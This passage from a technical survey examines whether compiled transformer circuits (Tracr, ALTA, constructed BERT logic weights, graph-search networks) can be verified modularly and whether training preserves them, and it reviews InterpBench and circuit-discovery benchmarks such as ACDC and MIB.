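The old end-to-end theorem, that the output is the number of a's, is now false. A theorem that the output is the number of b's would also be false, since a string without the pattern is a counterexample. But if the first two contracts still hold, a prover can keep them and prove a new contract only for the part of the model after the head. With an exact wrapper, the new contract would be that this part maps $1/(1+w)$ to $w + q$. The whole model would then count b's correctly, assuming the string has exactly $q$ more b's than a's.

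Nobody has checked any of these contracts on the fine-tuned weights, and attention maps are a poor substitute. The head's contract leaves little room for error because neighbouring counts give close values. The head should return 1/11 (about 0.091) for 10 a's and 1/12 (about 0.083) for 11. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the attention goes to wrong positions, the head returns $(1-\varepsilon)/11$ for 10 a's, which is closer to 1/12 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/24. If that 1/24 were spread over 40 other letters, each would get about 0.1% of the attention, which would be nearly invisible on a map. Jain and colleagues repeated the maps on three sample strings for each task, while a contract has to cover every string.

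A prover could start from the difference between the old and new layers. *TuCo* (2025), a method for measuring how much fine-tuning affects a language model's responses, treats a fine-tuned model as the original circuits plus new ones. It defines the contribution of fine-tuning at layer $l$ as

$$\Delta_l(x) = f_l^{\text{new}}(x) - f_l^{\text{old}}(x),$$

where both versions of the layer read the same residual stream $x$. We can calculate this without knowing the circuits. For a compiled model, we would also know which variable each direction originally held. If the old layer's output for a variable is within $\delta$ of the correct value, and $\Delta_l$ changes it by at most $\eta$ for every stream the fine-tuned model can produce, the new output is within $\delta + \eta$. For an untouched module, $\eta$ should be small, and for the wrapper it should be large. The hard part is bounding $\Delta_l$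 over all those streams, since the noise and training may have made each of them depend on the whole string.

### Later work on compiled and trained networks

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trace the idea of training a network that starts from explicit rules to Towell and Shavlik, who in 1994 compiled rules into a network's initial weights and then trained it. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to fine-tune a compiled transformer and then check its modules. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained language model to reproduce the internal values of a compiled one, and *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes exact circuits into pretrained weights without any gradient steps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from Tracr programs to produce transformers whose weights look like those of trained networks. *Compiling to recurrent neurons* comes closer,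 with recurrent networks that contain a compiled loop. In one task, the network had to blur an image of the digit $n$ exactly $n$ times, and the compiled loop helped it learn compared with a version whose coefficients had been randomized. This result doesn't show whether a compiled part keeps its function during training.

Research on learned language models suggests that circuits survive fine-tuning only in part. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a number-comparison task and found a circuit similar to the original. It also trained the model on corrupted data for another task, then reversed the corruption, and found new components in the resulting circuit. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) examined ten checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B during fine-tuning on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks.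 The circuits gained and lost components and connections, although on most tasks the circuit extracted at each checkpoint scored above 80% for faithfulness to the model at that checkpoint. A contract tied to particular heads and connections would therefore need to be checked again after each round of training, even if the model still performed the task.

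## Logic and graph algorithms: constructed solutions against learned ones

A compiled model proves that an architecture can express an algorithm, but gradient descent may never find that algorithm, and may not keep it even if training starts from it. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) calls the failure to find it an expressivity-trainability gap. Measuring this gap requires a correct solution and a trained network of the same or nearly the same design. Researchers have built such pairs for logic puzzles, parity and graph search.

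### Weights that make BERT solve logic puzzles

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, used BERT, a pretrained transformer whose standard version has 12 layers. Each of their SimpleLogic puzzles consists of facts, rules and a further statement, and the task is to decide whether the statement follows. For example, if Alice is quiet and tired, and the rules are "if quiet and tired, then slow" and "if slow, then late", then "Alice is late" follows in two steps. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives, whose ordinary meanings don't affect the answer, and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three conditions. No puzzle needs more than six steps. One of the team, Van den Broeck (2023), in *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, put the number of possible puzzles at about $10^{360}$.

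A simple algorithm called forward chaining solves all of them. It finds rules whose conditions are all known to be true, adds their conclusions to the known facts, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues worked out weights that make BERT do this. The first layer rewrites each rule as a vector with four slots, three for conditions and one for the conclusion, and fills any spare condition slots with a dummy that is always true. Each slot holds a signature that identifies an adjective, along with a truth value of 0 or 1. Every later layer does one step of forward chaining. Its attention heads copy truth values from conclusions to matching conditions, and its MLP then updates each rule's conclusion.

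The signatures are random 60-dimensional vectors of length 1. There are 150 adjectives, so the signatures have to overlap, but Zhang and colleagues keep every dot product below 0.5. The score between a condition with signature $a$ and a conclusion with signature $b$ and truth value $v$ is proportional to

$$\beta\left(a \cdot b + \tfrac{v}{4}\right).$$

This is $1.25\beta$ for a matching conclusion that is true, $\beta$ for a matching one that is false, and less than $0.75\beta$ for any other. If $\beta$ is large, the head attends almost entirely to true matching conclusions whenever there are any. The first layer also adds a dummy rule "if false, then P" for each adjective P, so that the head has something to match even when no other rule concludes P. These rules serve the same purpose as the BOS token in Tracr.

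If $s$ is the sum of a rule's three condition values, the MLP computes the conclusion as

$$10\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2.4)].$$

The two parts fit together as a pair of contracts.

| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Every conclusion's truth value is exactly 0 or 1 | Every condition's value is within 0.2 of the correct one |
| MLP | Every condition's value is within 0.2 of the correct one | Every conclusion's truth value is exactly 0 or 1 |

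If all three conditions are true, they sum to at least 2.4, which gives exactly 1, and if any is false, the sum is at most 2.2, which gives exactly 0. All the reasoning layers have the same weights, so one pair of contracts covers every layer, and the proof extends to the full stack by induction. The proof can be modular even though the network's variables overlap, because the heads require only a gap between scores, not exact zeros.

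BERT with $n$ layers can handle $n-2$ steps, because one layer parses the input and the last one copies the answer to where BERT reads it out. Zhang and colleagues implemented the 12-layer version, which solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. Their written proof omits layer normalization, which BERT applies in every layer, so strictly speaking, the contracts above describe a simplified model.

### What BERT learned from examples

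Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT on puzzles and answers. They generated the puzzles with two methods, each of which can produce any puzzle in the space. The rule-first method picks facts and rules at random and computes the answer. The label-first method randomly decides which adjectives are true and then writes facts and rules to fit. Each method supplied 560,000 puzzles, including those held back for testing. Choosing uniformly from all possible puzzles would give poor training data, since more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

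The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of steps a puzzle needs.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
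| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Forward chaining works equally well however the puzzle is written, so a model that had learned it would not show these drops. Training on both kinds of puzzle didn't help much either. A small change to the label-first method still lowered accuracy on six-step puzzles to 55%.

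Zhang and colleagues argue that BERT relied on statistical features, which are simple properties of a puzzle that correlate with its answer. One such feature is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules tend to have the answer "true". Among rule-first puzzles, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

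To check whether BERT used the number of rules to predict the answer, they discarded puzzles until half the answers were "true" for every number of rules up to 80. On six-step puzzles, the accuracy of the model trained on ordinary rule-first data fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when they tested it on the balanced set. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on label-first puzzles, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on ordinary data. So BERT did use the number of rules, and removing that shortcut helped, but most of the gap remained.

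Removing several features at once requires generating much more data than removing one. When a puzzle has 15 facts, the answer is "true" 90.8% of the time, so balancing those puzzles requires generating at least 5.5 times as much data as one keeps. When the average rule length and the number of rules are also fixed, the answer is "true" 99.1% of the time, and the minimum rises to 55.6 times. Zhang and colleagues argue that there are countless such features, many too complicated for anyone to write down.

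I think BERT may have learned some real reasoning. The model trained on rule-first puzzles got 99.3% of two-step label-first puzzles right, so it may carry out a few steps properly and guess when a puzzle needs more. The evidence is weaker for the model trained on label-first puzzles, which got only 66.9% of one-step rule-first puzzles right. The distinction matters little for verification. The claim that a network answers every SimpleLogic puzzle correctly is true of the constructed weights but false of the learned ones, so no method, modular or otherwise, can prove it for the learned network.

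Van den Broeck said in 2023 that bigger transformers would not solve the problem, because the models were already 99% accurate. Training does little to move a larger model away from a shortcut that almost always works on its training data. But this argument doesn't easily extend to current language models, which train on far more varied data and can write out intermediate steps.

### Loops and sparse rules in ALTA

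Parity is the even simpler task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. No C-RASP program can compute it for strings of every length, but Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, show that a transformer can if it has enough layers. ALTA is a language and compiler from Google that builds on RASP and Tracr. It gives all layers the same weights, so a program can contain a loop, and each layer runs one iteration. The program can also signal when it has finished, so longer inputs get more layers.

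ALTA also represents an MLP as a list of rules, with one hidden unit per rule, while Tracr uses a lookup table that needs a hidden unit for every combination of input values. One ALTA program solves SCAN, a benchmark that requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

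Both changes should make modular proofs easier. A contract for one layer covers every iteration of the loop, as with the shortest-path network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified, and a prover can check the MLP rule by rule. ALTA also catches an error that Tracr misses. Its interpreter runs programs without a network, and if a head that should copy one categorical value selects none or several, the interpreter stops as soon as a later operation tries to use the result. This check covers only the inputs someone runs, so a proof would still have to show that the error can't occur on the others.

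An ALTA program can compute parity by passing a running answer along the string. Each position starts with its own digit, and only the first is marked as done. In every layer, a position whose left neighbour is done combines the neighbour's answer with its own digit and marks itself as done. On 1, 0, 1, the second position gets the answer 1 in the first layer and the third gets 0 in the second layer, so the string has an even number of 1s. A string of length $N$ takes $N - 1$ layers.

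Shaw and colleagues compare three parity programs. Two work sequentially and differ in how a position finds its neighbour. The absolute version looks up the neighbour's position number, and the relative version always looks one place to the left. The third program, Sum + Modulo, needs only one layer. An attention head counts the 1s, and the MLP has rules that give the parity of each possible total. All three compiled models were right on every test string.

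### Which parity program training resembles

Shaw and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. The models could handle some of the longer strings, but not those with more 1s than they had seen in training. Sum + Modulo would fail in the same way if it had rules only for the totals in the training data. It could handle a 30-digit string with twelve 1s, but would have no rule for one with twenty-five.

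A transformer with shared weights and enough layers could in theory have learned the relative sequential program, which works for any length the number of layers allows, but none of the trained models behaved as if it had. The result also goes against the idea that training tends towards the program with the fewest rules, since the relative program has 7 rules and Sum + Modulo has 31 when only those required by the training strings are counted. Training seems to have tended towards the program with the fewest layers instead. The result on SCAN was similar: the ALTA program can take 512 layers, and trained transformers generalised poorly however many layers they had.

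This comparison covers only the models' mistakes, so another algorithm that fails on the same strings would look identical. Telling the two apart requires examining the network's internals, as researchers do when they translate trained transformers back into RASP.

### Training on the intermediate steps

Gradient descent might find the sequential program if training supplied more than final answers. Shaw and colleagues ran each program on the training strings and recorded the value of every variable before and after every layer's MLP. They trained an MLP to reproduce these steps while keeping the rest of the network as compiled. With this trace supervision, a network learned the relative program, and it worked on the longer test strings. The absolute program still failed on them because training never used the later positions. Sum + Modulo still failed on strings with too many 1s.

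Shaw and colleagues can predict these outcomes without training anything. They remove every rule, and every condition within a rule, that makes no difference on the training data. They call the result the minimal version of the program and check whether it still works on the test data. For all three parity programs, networks trained on traces generalised as the minimal version did.

They also prove a theorem about whether a compiled solution is stable. It assumes that the training loss measures how well the MLP reproduces the program's steps and adds a penalty on the size of the weights. If the program is already minimal for the training data, the compiled MLP is a strict coordinate-wise local optimum, so a small change to any one weight makes the loss worse. Otherwise, it is not such an optimum, and the data leave some of its weights undetermined.

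Gradient descent changes many weights at once, though, and a coordinate-wise optimum doesn't rule out an improvement of that kind. Take the function

$$f(x, y) = x^2 + y^2 - 3xy.$$

At $x = y = 0$, changing either variable alone increases $f$, but changing both by the same amount $t$ lowers it to $-t^2$. The theorem also applies only to training on traces, so it doesn't cover a compiled model that someone trains further on inputs and final answers.

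### Graph search with attention

Saldyt and Kambhampati did train compiled networks further, using graph attention networks, which are close relatives of transformers. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. The network keeps a vector for each node, and at every step each node takes a softmax-weighted average over the nodes it has an edge to. A mask enforces this by adding about $-10^9$ to the score of every pair without an edge before the softmax. If all pairs have edges, every node can attend to every other, as in an unmasked transformer. If each node has edges only to itself and earlier nodes, the mask is the causal one that language models use. The network computes scores a little differently from a transformer, by adding features of the two nodes and the edge instead of multiplying two vectors.

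The study covers three textbook algorithms. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of a starting node, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before backing up to try another. Bellman-Ford finds the shortest route from the starting node to every other node by repeatedly checking whether going through a neighbour would be shorter.

Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks on all three but show compiled versions of only breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford. The smallest compiled network has about 500 parameters, and each node's vector has four entries. For Bellman-Ford, a node might hold (1.25, 0, 0.25, 0.75). These are its distance from the start, whether the search has reached it, the number of the previous node on its route and its own number. At each step, attention selects the already reached neighbour that gives the shortest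 total distance, and the node's entries change to match.

The compiled networks differ slightly from a standard graph attention network, in which the length of an edge can influence which neighbour a node attends to, but not the values it copies. The standard network therefore has no natural place to add up distances, so Saldyt and Kambhampati added layers for this. They also added a matrix of attention biases whose size depends on the number of nodes, so a network with it can't run on larger graphs.

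### Accurate networks that don't follow the algorithm

The table gives average accuracy on graphs larger than those in training, with the best run in brackets. "Traces" means that the networks also had to predict the algorithm's intermediate steps.

| Training | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Bellman-Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 94.8% (99.7%) | 11.8% (21.0%) | 86.6% (92.2%) |
| Without traces | 98.7% (100.0%) | 16.5% (20.6%) | 90.1% (91.8%) |

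All three reached about 99% on graphs of the sizes they had trained on. The missing route for edge lengths can't explain much of the gap for Bellman-Ford, since adding it raised the average to 90.7% but the best run only to 92.7%. Saldyt and Kambhampati also trained the tiny four-entry networks from 1,024 random starting points. With the modified design, which has an exact solution, the best Bellman-Ford network reached 88.8% and the best breadth-first network reached 99.3%.

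High accuracy was also a poor guide to faithfulness. Saldyt and Kambhampati measured whether a network could predict the algorithm's intermediate steps and whether its attention matched the compiled network's. The predictions were good for the first few steps and then got worse. The attention barely resembled the compiled network's even in the early steps, and then diverged further. Both happened even in breadth-first networks, which were almost always right. Across networks, they found no strong relation between these measures and accuracy. They acknowledge that a network might contain the right information in a form that its predictions of the intermediate steps don't reveal.

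A prover could verify the compiled Bellman-Ford network by induction, using the natural contract that after $k$ steps each node holds the length of its shortest route with at most $k$ edges. A learned network that stops tracking these distances after a few steps doesn't satisfy that contract, even where its final answers are right. This makes a modular proof difficult, because the prover would have to discover what the network tracks instead.

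The traces had much less effect here than in ALTA, and the two set-ups differ enough to explain this. Shaw and colleagues compiled everything except the MLP, which they trained on the program's exact inputs and outputs at each step. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained the whole network and had it predict the traces as an extra output, so it could predict them badly and still find the answer some other way.

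### Are sequential algorithms harder to learn?

Saldyt and Kambhampati's main hypothesis is that gradient descent learns shallow, parallel algorithms best. They express this with the complexity class NC, which contains the problems that many processors working together can solve in very few steps. Breadth-first search belongs to NC, while depth-first search is thought not to. Depth-first search also has longer traces that contain more information, so they tested whether this explained its lower accuracy. Accuracy was still 92.9% when they artificially lengthened the breadth-first traces, and still only 11.7% when they simplified the depth-first traces.

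These controls make trace length and complexity unlikely explanations, but three algorithms are weak evidence for a claim about a whole complexity class. The parity result is consistent with that claim, and Saldyt and Kambhampati cite it as support. However, NC is a class of problems, so parity is in NC whichever program computes it. The parity result supports a narrower claim, that training tends to produce programs that need few sequential steps.

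### Training a compiled solution further

Saldyt and Kambhampati then started training from compiled weights, an approach they trace to 2016 work on adaptive neural compilation. Accuracy averaged 80.8% in one set of runs and 82.0% in the other, with standard deviations of about 15 percentage points. The best runs ended at 97.7% and 100%. Results depended heavily on the order of the training examples. The compiled solutions were therefore unstable, though not every run lost them.

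They write that Zhang and colleagues found the same instability in transformers, with further training leading away from the constructed logic solution. But Zhang and colleagues' paper describes no experiment that continues training from the constructed weights, so it doesn't measure how stable the logic solution is.

The drift may occur partly because a correct solution isn't necessarily at a minimum of the training loss. If the gradient were zero for every example, the order of the examples could not matter. Saldyt and Kambhampati point to the noise from training on small batches, and in their plots the loss rises more steeply around the compiled solutions than around the learned ones. The optimizer may matter too. Saldyt and Kambhampati used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, while Jain and colleagues avoided such optimizers when they fine-tuned Tracr models. Nobody has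 checked whether the damaged graph networks still contain the compiled algorithm behind a wrapper.

Another explanation, which Saldyt and Kambhampati raise themselves, is that the encoding is at fault, not the algorithm. Their compiled networks have mostly zero weights and keep each variable in a single number, a weakness they call the scalar bottleneck. With 16 nodes, for example, the node numbers are about 0.06 apart, so an error of just over 0.03 in one entry is enough to make the network name the wrong node. A learned network can spread the same information over many dimensions, so a small error in one does less harm. We could test this explanation by compiling the same algorithm with each variable spread across many dimensions and training it further, but Saldyt and Kambhampati leave denser encodings to future work.

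The encoding could well explain the instability. It is a weaker explanation for the gap in learning, because a network trained from scratch can learn a dense encoding, and the best depth-first network still got only about 21% right on larger graphs.

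## InterpBench: trained models with a known circuit

In 2024 Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to combine the known circuits of compiled models with the realistic weights of learned ones in *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers. They trained each one from random weights by gradient descent, with a loss that penalised it whenever its internal values departed from a known program. When Jain and colleagues or Saldyt and Kambhampati trained compiled networks further, their loss had no such term to protect the original algorithm.

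### Swapping values between two runs

The training method relies on interchange interventions. To make one, we run a model on one input, the base, but replace one internal value with the value it takes on another input, the source. If a program correctly describes the network, making the same replacement in the program and the network should give the same output.

Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso explain this in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* with a network that adds three numbers. It could add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Suppose we think a certain attention head holds the intermediate sum. We take 2, 3, 4 as the base input and 6, 1, 5 as the source input, and replace the base's intermediate sum with the source's.

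| Program | Intermediate sum on the source | Output on the base after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b) + c | 6 + 1 = 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| a + (b + c) | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 |

Without a swap, both programs return the same output on every input, including 9 for the base and 12 for the source, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them. If we swap the head's value in the network, an output of 11 supports the first program and an output of 8 supports the second. If the output stays at 9, the head probably plays no part in the sum.

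Testing one pair of inputs gives only one piece of evidence. Geiger, Wu and colleagues define a match between program and network as agreement for every possible base and source input. They turned the test into a training method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).

### Three losses

InterpBench uses strict interchange intervention training, a stricter version of their method. Before training, the researchers decide which part of the new network should implement each part of the program. They assign each MLP of the compiled model to the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each attention head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The new networks have up to four heads per layer and the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some of the new networks' heads are left outside the circuit.

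Training then repeats three steps on pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$. In the first step, the researchers pick a variable $V$ of the program, swap it in both the program $P$ and the network $M$, and penalise any difference between the outputs. In the second, they pick a component $U$ outside the circuit, swap it in the network alone, and penalise any departure from the correct answer $y_b$. In the third, they run the network normally and penalise wrong answers. If $M_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when $V$ has its value from $s$, the losses are

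$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{interchange}} &= \ell\big(P_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; M_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} &= \ell\big(y_b,\; M_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} &= \ell\big(y_b,\; M(b)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\ell$ is squared error for numerical outputs and cross-entropy for categories. The compiled model plays the part of the program and supplies the target outputs.

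The strict loss is new. Without it, components outside the circuit can still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes $3x + 2$ and a network of three units, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the circuit's unit holds $3x + 2$, the other two hold $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three. Its answers are always right because the extra units cancel. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, swapping the circuit's unit changes the output from 5 to 14, which matches the program. Both of the older losses are therefore zero. But swapping the unit that holds $x$ changes the output from 5 to 8, although this unit is supposed to have no effect.

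In a retrospective on InterpBench, Gupta writes that Geiger and colleagues had offered a proof that zero loss makes the program a faithful abstraction of the network. The proof considers only interventions on the parts assigned to the program, so it covers a network like the one above. The problem also arose in practice, where several components outside the circuit had large effects on the output in networks trained without the strict loss. Training with the strict loss nearly eliminated these effects.

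For a verifier, the strict loss is a trained form of non-interference, but it is weaker than the zeros in a compiled model in at least two ways. First, a component outside the circuit can still add a constant, because swapping a constant between two inputs changes nothing. Second, the original method swapped one such component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that a network could learn redundant components, so that whenever one is swapped, another compensates. They therefore included each component outside the circuit in the swap with a probability of 50%. The random choice matters, because swapping all of them at once can also hide errors. In the $3x + 2$ network, swapping both extra units gives 5 + 4 − 4 = 5, which is the correct answer.

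### Getting language models to write RASP

A benchmark needs many programs, and RASP is awkward to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried to have language models do it. Their longest prompt explained the language and its five main operations, included parts of Tracr's source code and 20 example programs, and described the task, such as replacing each element with 0 or 1 according to whether its position is even or odd. A program counted as correct if it passed five checks:

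1. It runs without errors.
2. It agrees with a handwritten Python function on 1,000 random inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which looks for programs that Tracr would translate wrongly.
4. It compiles.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right answers on the same 1,000 inputs.

With up to five attempts per task, GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct RASP programs for 57 of 101 tasks, most of them easy. When it could use Python, it solved 96%. Weighting each task by the number of RASP operations it needs lowers the RASP score to 0.29 out of 1. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs by hand and released 121 programs in total, most with 3 to 10 operations and the longest with 43. They attributed the low score to how little RASP the models had seen in training and expected it to improve. The score is probably a poor guide to current models, since the models tested were from 2024 and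 Claude Opus 5.5 was able to write certified network weights directly for Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

The second and fifth checks are tests, not proofs, so a program that fails on rare inputs could pass. This matters less for a benchmark than it might seem, because a program that computes something slightly different from its description still defines a circuit that a network can learn to follow.

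### The 86 models

Fifty-nine of InterpBench's programs come from TracrBench and 26 from GPT-4. The remaining model follows a circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its program is a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small. One head finds the repeated name, a second passes this on, and a third raises the probability of every name except the repeated one. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

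Gupta and colleagues report two scores. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the network and the program agree after a swap inside the circuit. The strict version measures how often the network's output stays the same after a swap outside the circuit. They trained the 16 main models until both scores reached 100% on held-out data. The 69 models they added later from other Tracr programs score between 99.90% and 100% on the first measure and between 99.62% and 100% on the second.

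The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Many of the programs only change each element separately, for example by adding 1, squaring it or taking its cosine, and so have nearly the same circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) dropped 48 of the models because their circuits duplicated those of eight others, and one more because the released model was defective. The paper also tried to extend the collection by applying the same training method to 30 more TracrBench programs. Only eight passed. In 21 cases the trained network did not reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile. So gradient descent under these losses often fails to find a network that follows a given program.

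### How realistic are the weights?

Gupta and colleagues made three transformers of the same size for `frac_prevs`, the program that computes the running fraction of x's. They compiled one, trained another with the strict method, and trained the third ordinarily, on only inputs and answers. They compared the distributions of the models' weights using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 between the compiled and ordinarily trained models, and 0.16 between the strictly and ordinarily trained models.

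This comparison shows that the weights have similar sizes, which is a fairly weak kind of resemblance. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would leave their distribution unchanged but break the network. Gupta and colleagues also compared the models' behaviour. They removed the parts that a circuit-discovery method rated as unimportant and measured how accuracy fell as they removed more. Across five tasks, the accuracy curves for strictly trained and ordinarily trained models had an average correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled and ordinarily trained models.

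The models are still unusual in other ways. They have no layer normalization because they inherit Tracr's architecture, and they probably have little or no superposition. Their gradients are also very small, possibly because training continued until both intervention scores were perfect.

Their circuits are also much more sharply separated from the rest of the network than circuits in a language model are. In the InterpBench model for indirect object identification, swapping a component inside the circuit changes the output in at least 48% of cases, and swapping one outside it changes the output in at most 0.1%. Gupta and colleagues measured the same effects in GPT-2 small, using the circuit that researchers had found by hand. The averages there were 2.8% for components inside the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, and some components outside had larger effects than some inside. These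 averages leave out the first layer's MLP, which isn't part of the published circuit but changed the output in 99.9% of cases when swapped. If this circuit is typical, learned models may not have the kind of boundary that InterpBench trains into its networks.

### Methods that look for circuits

InterpBench is mainly meant to test automatic methods for finding circuits. One of the best known is ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It treats the network as a graph, with an edge wherever one component's output can feed into another. Working backwards from the network's output, ACDC replaces what passes along each edge with a value from another input. If the network's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. The remaining edges are the proposed circuit.

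Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled models, one for `frac_prevs` and one for reversing a sequence. When they replaced values with zeros, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero. This was weak evidence that ACDC would work elsewhere. Almost all parts of a trained model have nonzero outputs, but the unused parts of a compiled model already output exactly zero. Replacing their output with zero therefore changes nothing, and even the smallest threshold separates them from the rest.

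ACDC also did poorly on both compiled models when it used values from other inputs, which is how Conmy and colleagues preferred to run it. One likely reason is that some edges carry the same information on every input. For example, the averaging head in `frac_prevs` attends based only on position, and the position information is the same for every input. Swapping that information between inputs has no effect, so ACDC would delete an edge that the program needs.

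Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main InterpBench models and scored them by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a method ranks a random edge of the circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns an on/off mask for the components, whereas Conmy and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge. It did not differ significantly from a version of attribution patching that averages the gradients at several points between the original and replacement inputs. The simpler gradient method may have done badly because these models have unusually small gradients, in which case the ranking partly reflects how Gupta and colleagues trained them.

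### Later benchmarks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark for interpretability methods, built mostly from ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows these models' true circuits, so the benchmark measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. To include one case with a known answer, the team followed InterpBench and trained a model to implement a circuit for indirect object identification.

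On that model, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.81, and random scores gave 0.44. Edge activation patching, which measures the exact effect of replacing each edge instead of estimating it, surprisingly scored 0.28, so it tended to rank the circuit's edges below the others. On GPT-2 small, the same method found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour better than those of any other method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is slow, or that replacing edges one at a time may miss how they work together. One model is not enough to decide between these explanations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that combining several methods was particularly effective in a competition built on the benchmark.

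The benchmark also uses interchange interventions to test whether language models follow a proposed algorithm. One candidate is adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 (the base) with the carry from 30 + 47 (the source) changes it from 1 to 0, so the program's answer drops from 42 to 32. The researchers looked for a part of the residual stream where a swap has the same effect. When they used a method that learns which directions to swap, Llama 3.1 8B's output matched the program's in 65% of cases at the best layer. The model may add in some other way, or it may store the carry somewhere the researchers did not search.

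Tan and colleagues instead used InterpBench as training data. They trained a graph neural network on models with known circuits, then had it predict the circuits of 16 held-out models. Its median AUROC was 0.946, which fell to 0.926 when they stopped it from passing information between connected edges. The network was competitive with the older methods but did not beat them all, and the ranking depended on how they computed the ROC curve. When they included every possible threshold, ACDC had the highest median, at 0.979.

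These high scores don't show that the methods can supply the module boundaries for a proof. The true circuit contains a median of only 5.7% of the graph's edges, so a method can rank most edges correctly and still make many mistakes at the top of its list. Tan and colleagues also limited each method to circuits no larger than the true one. Precision is the share of the chosen edges that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit that the method finds.

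| Method | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Graph neural network | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Even ACDC typically misses more than 40% of a circuit under this limit. A prover that relied on its result would leave out connections that the network uses, and the contracts would probably be false. These models are very small and were trained to have a clean circuit, so I expect boundaries from the same methods to be less reliable in a language model.

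Gupta himself doubts that the approach has much of a future. In his retrospective, he calls the work elegant but "completely useless", because it was hard to get working even on Tracr programs and the number of possible interventions grows exponentially with the number of components.

### Known boundaries in dense weights

InterpBench may be more useful for verification than for the purpose Gupta intended. Each model comes with a list of which heads and MLPs belong to the circuit and what each should compute, but its weights are dense, so non-interference is harder to check than in a compiled model. If a proof fails, a misplaced boundary is a less likely cause than in a learned model.

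The list doesn't specify how the network stores its variables. In the `frac_prevs` model, we know which MLP should flag the x's, but not which direction of the residual stream holds the flag, or whether a high or low value marks an x. The interchange loss compares only final outputs, so any encoding works as long as the averaging head can read what the MLP writes. As with the sorting model that changed its encoding under compression, a contract here needs a decoder, which the prover has to find.

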